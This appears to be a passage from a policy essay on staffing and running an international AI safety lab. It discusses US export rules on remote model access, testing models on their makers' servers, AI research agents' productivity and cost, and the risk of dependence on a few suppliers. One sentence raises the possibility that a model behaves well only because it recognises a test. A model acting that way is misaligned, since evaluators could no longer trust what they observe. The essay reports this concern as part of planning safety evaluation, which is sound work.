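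Access to unreleased models is even harder to get. For years the Commerce Department held that a foreigner who used software on an American server without downloading it had not received an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this position on rented computing to a 2009 advisory opinion, which the department reaffirmed in 2014. The November rule narrowed the exception for computing power. It also removed the special control on model weights, but foreigners can still lose access to models. In June 2026, a single order stopped them from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

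The most realistic arrangement would leave each model with the company that built it. Researchers at the lab would design a test together, send it to the company's servers and study the answers. The same arrangement would apply to Chinese companies' models. These tests could show whether a model helps with cyberattacks. Studying what happens inside a model usually requires its weights, so for that research the lab would have to use models that anyone can download. Each side would also have to trust that the other side's companies had connected the right model, so each might want an observer in the other's server room.

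### If AI does more of the research

All this assumes that the lab needs 150 senior people, and it may soon need fewer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March.

AI agents' ability varies a lot between tasks. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the harder coding tasks for systems that run models. Longer tasks also need more supervision. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

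It is unclear how much more research this produces. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research staff get about three workdays of effort from agents for every eight hours a person works. But eWeek points out that OpenAI has not shown that three times the effort produces three times as much research. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August 2026, but they also had much more computing power than before, so the record cannot be credited to the agents alone.

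If AI agents let each researcher do 50% more work, 100 people could do the work of 150. If 10% of the suitable local people joined, Zurich would then need to bring in only 20 people from elsewhere instead of 70, and Vienna 90 instead of 140. Zurich would keep its advantage, but the other cities would be less impractical.

A safety lab might gain less from AI agents than OpenAI does. Agents could run thousands of tests overnight and watch for odd results, which is similar to the monitoring they already do well. But somebody still has to decide whether a test measures the right thing, and whether a model behaved well only because it recognized the test. A government that distrusts its rival's models is also unlikely to accept a safety report that one of them wrote. American and Chinese agents could check each other's work, but people both sides trust would have to settle the disagreements.

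Agents are also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. For 150 people working 220 days a year, that would be about $79 million, in the same range as the lab's payroll. Help Net Security reports that researchers in OpenAI's top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. At $7,000 a day, the lab would spend $231 million a year. It might get a discount, or the companies might donate the use of their models, but they could also withdraw it.

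The lab would therefore depend more on a few suppliers as it needed fewer people. Another American order like the one of June 2026 could suddenly cut off its access to its best agents. The lab could keep a reserve of agents built on Chinese models that anyone can download, which no American order could switch off, but it would still need enough chips of its own to run them.
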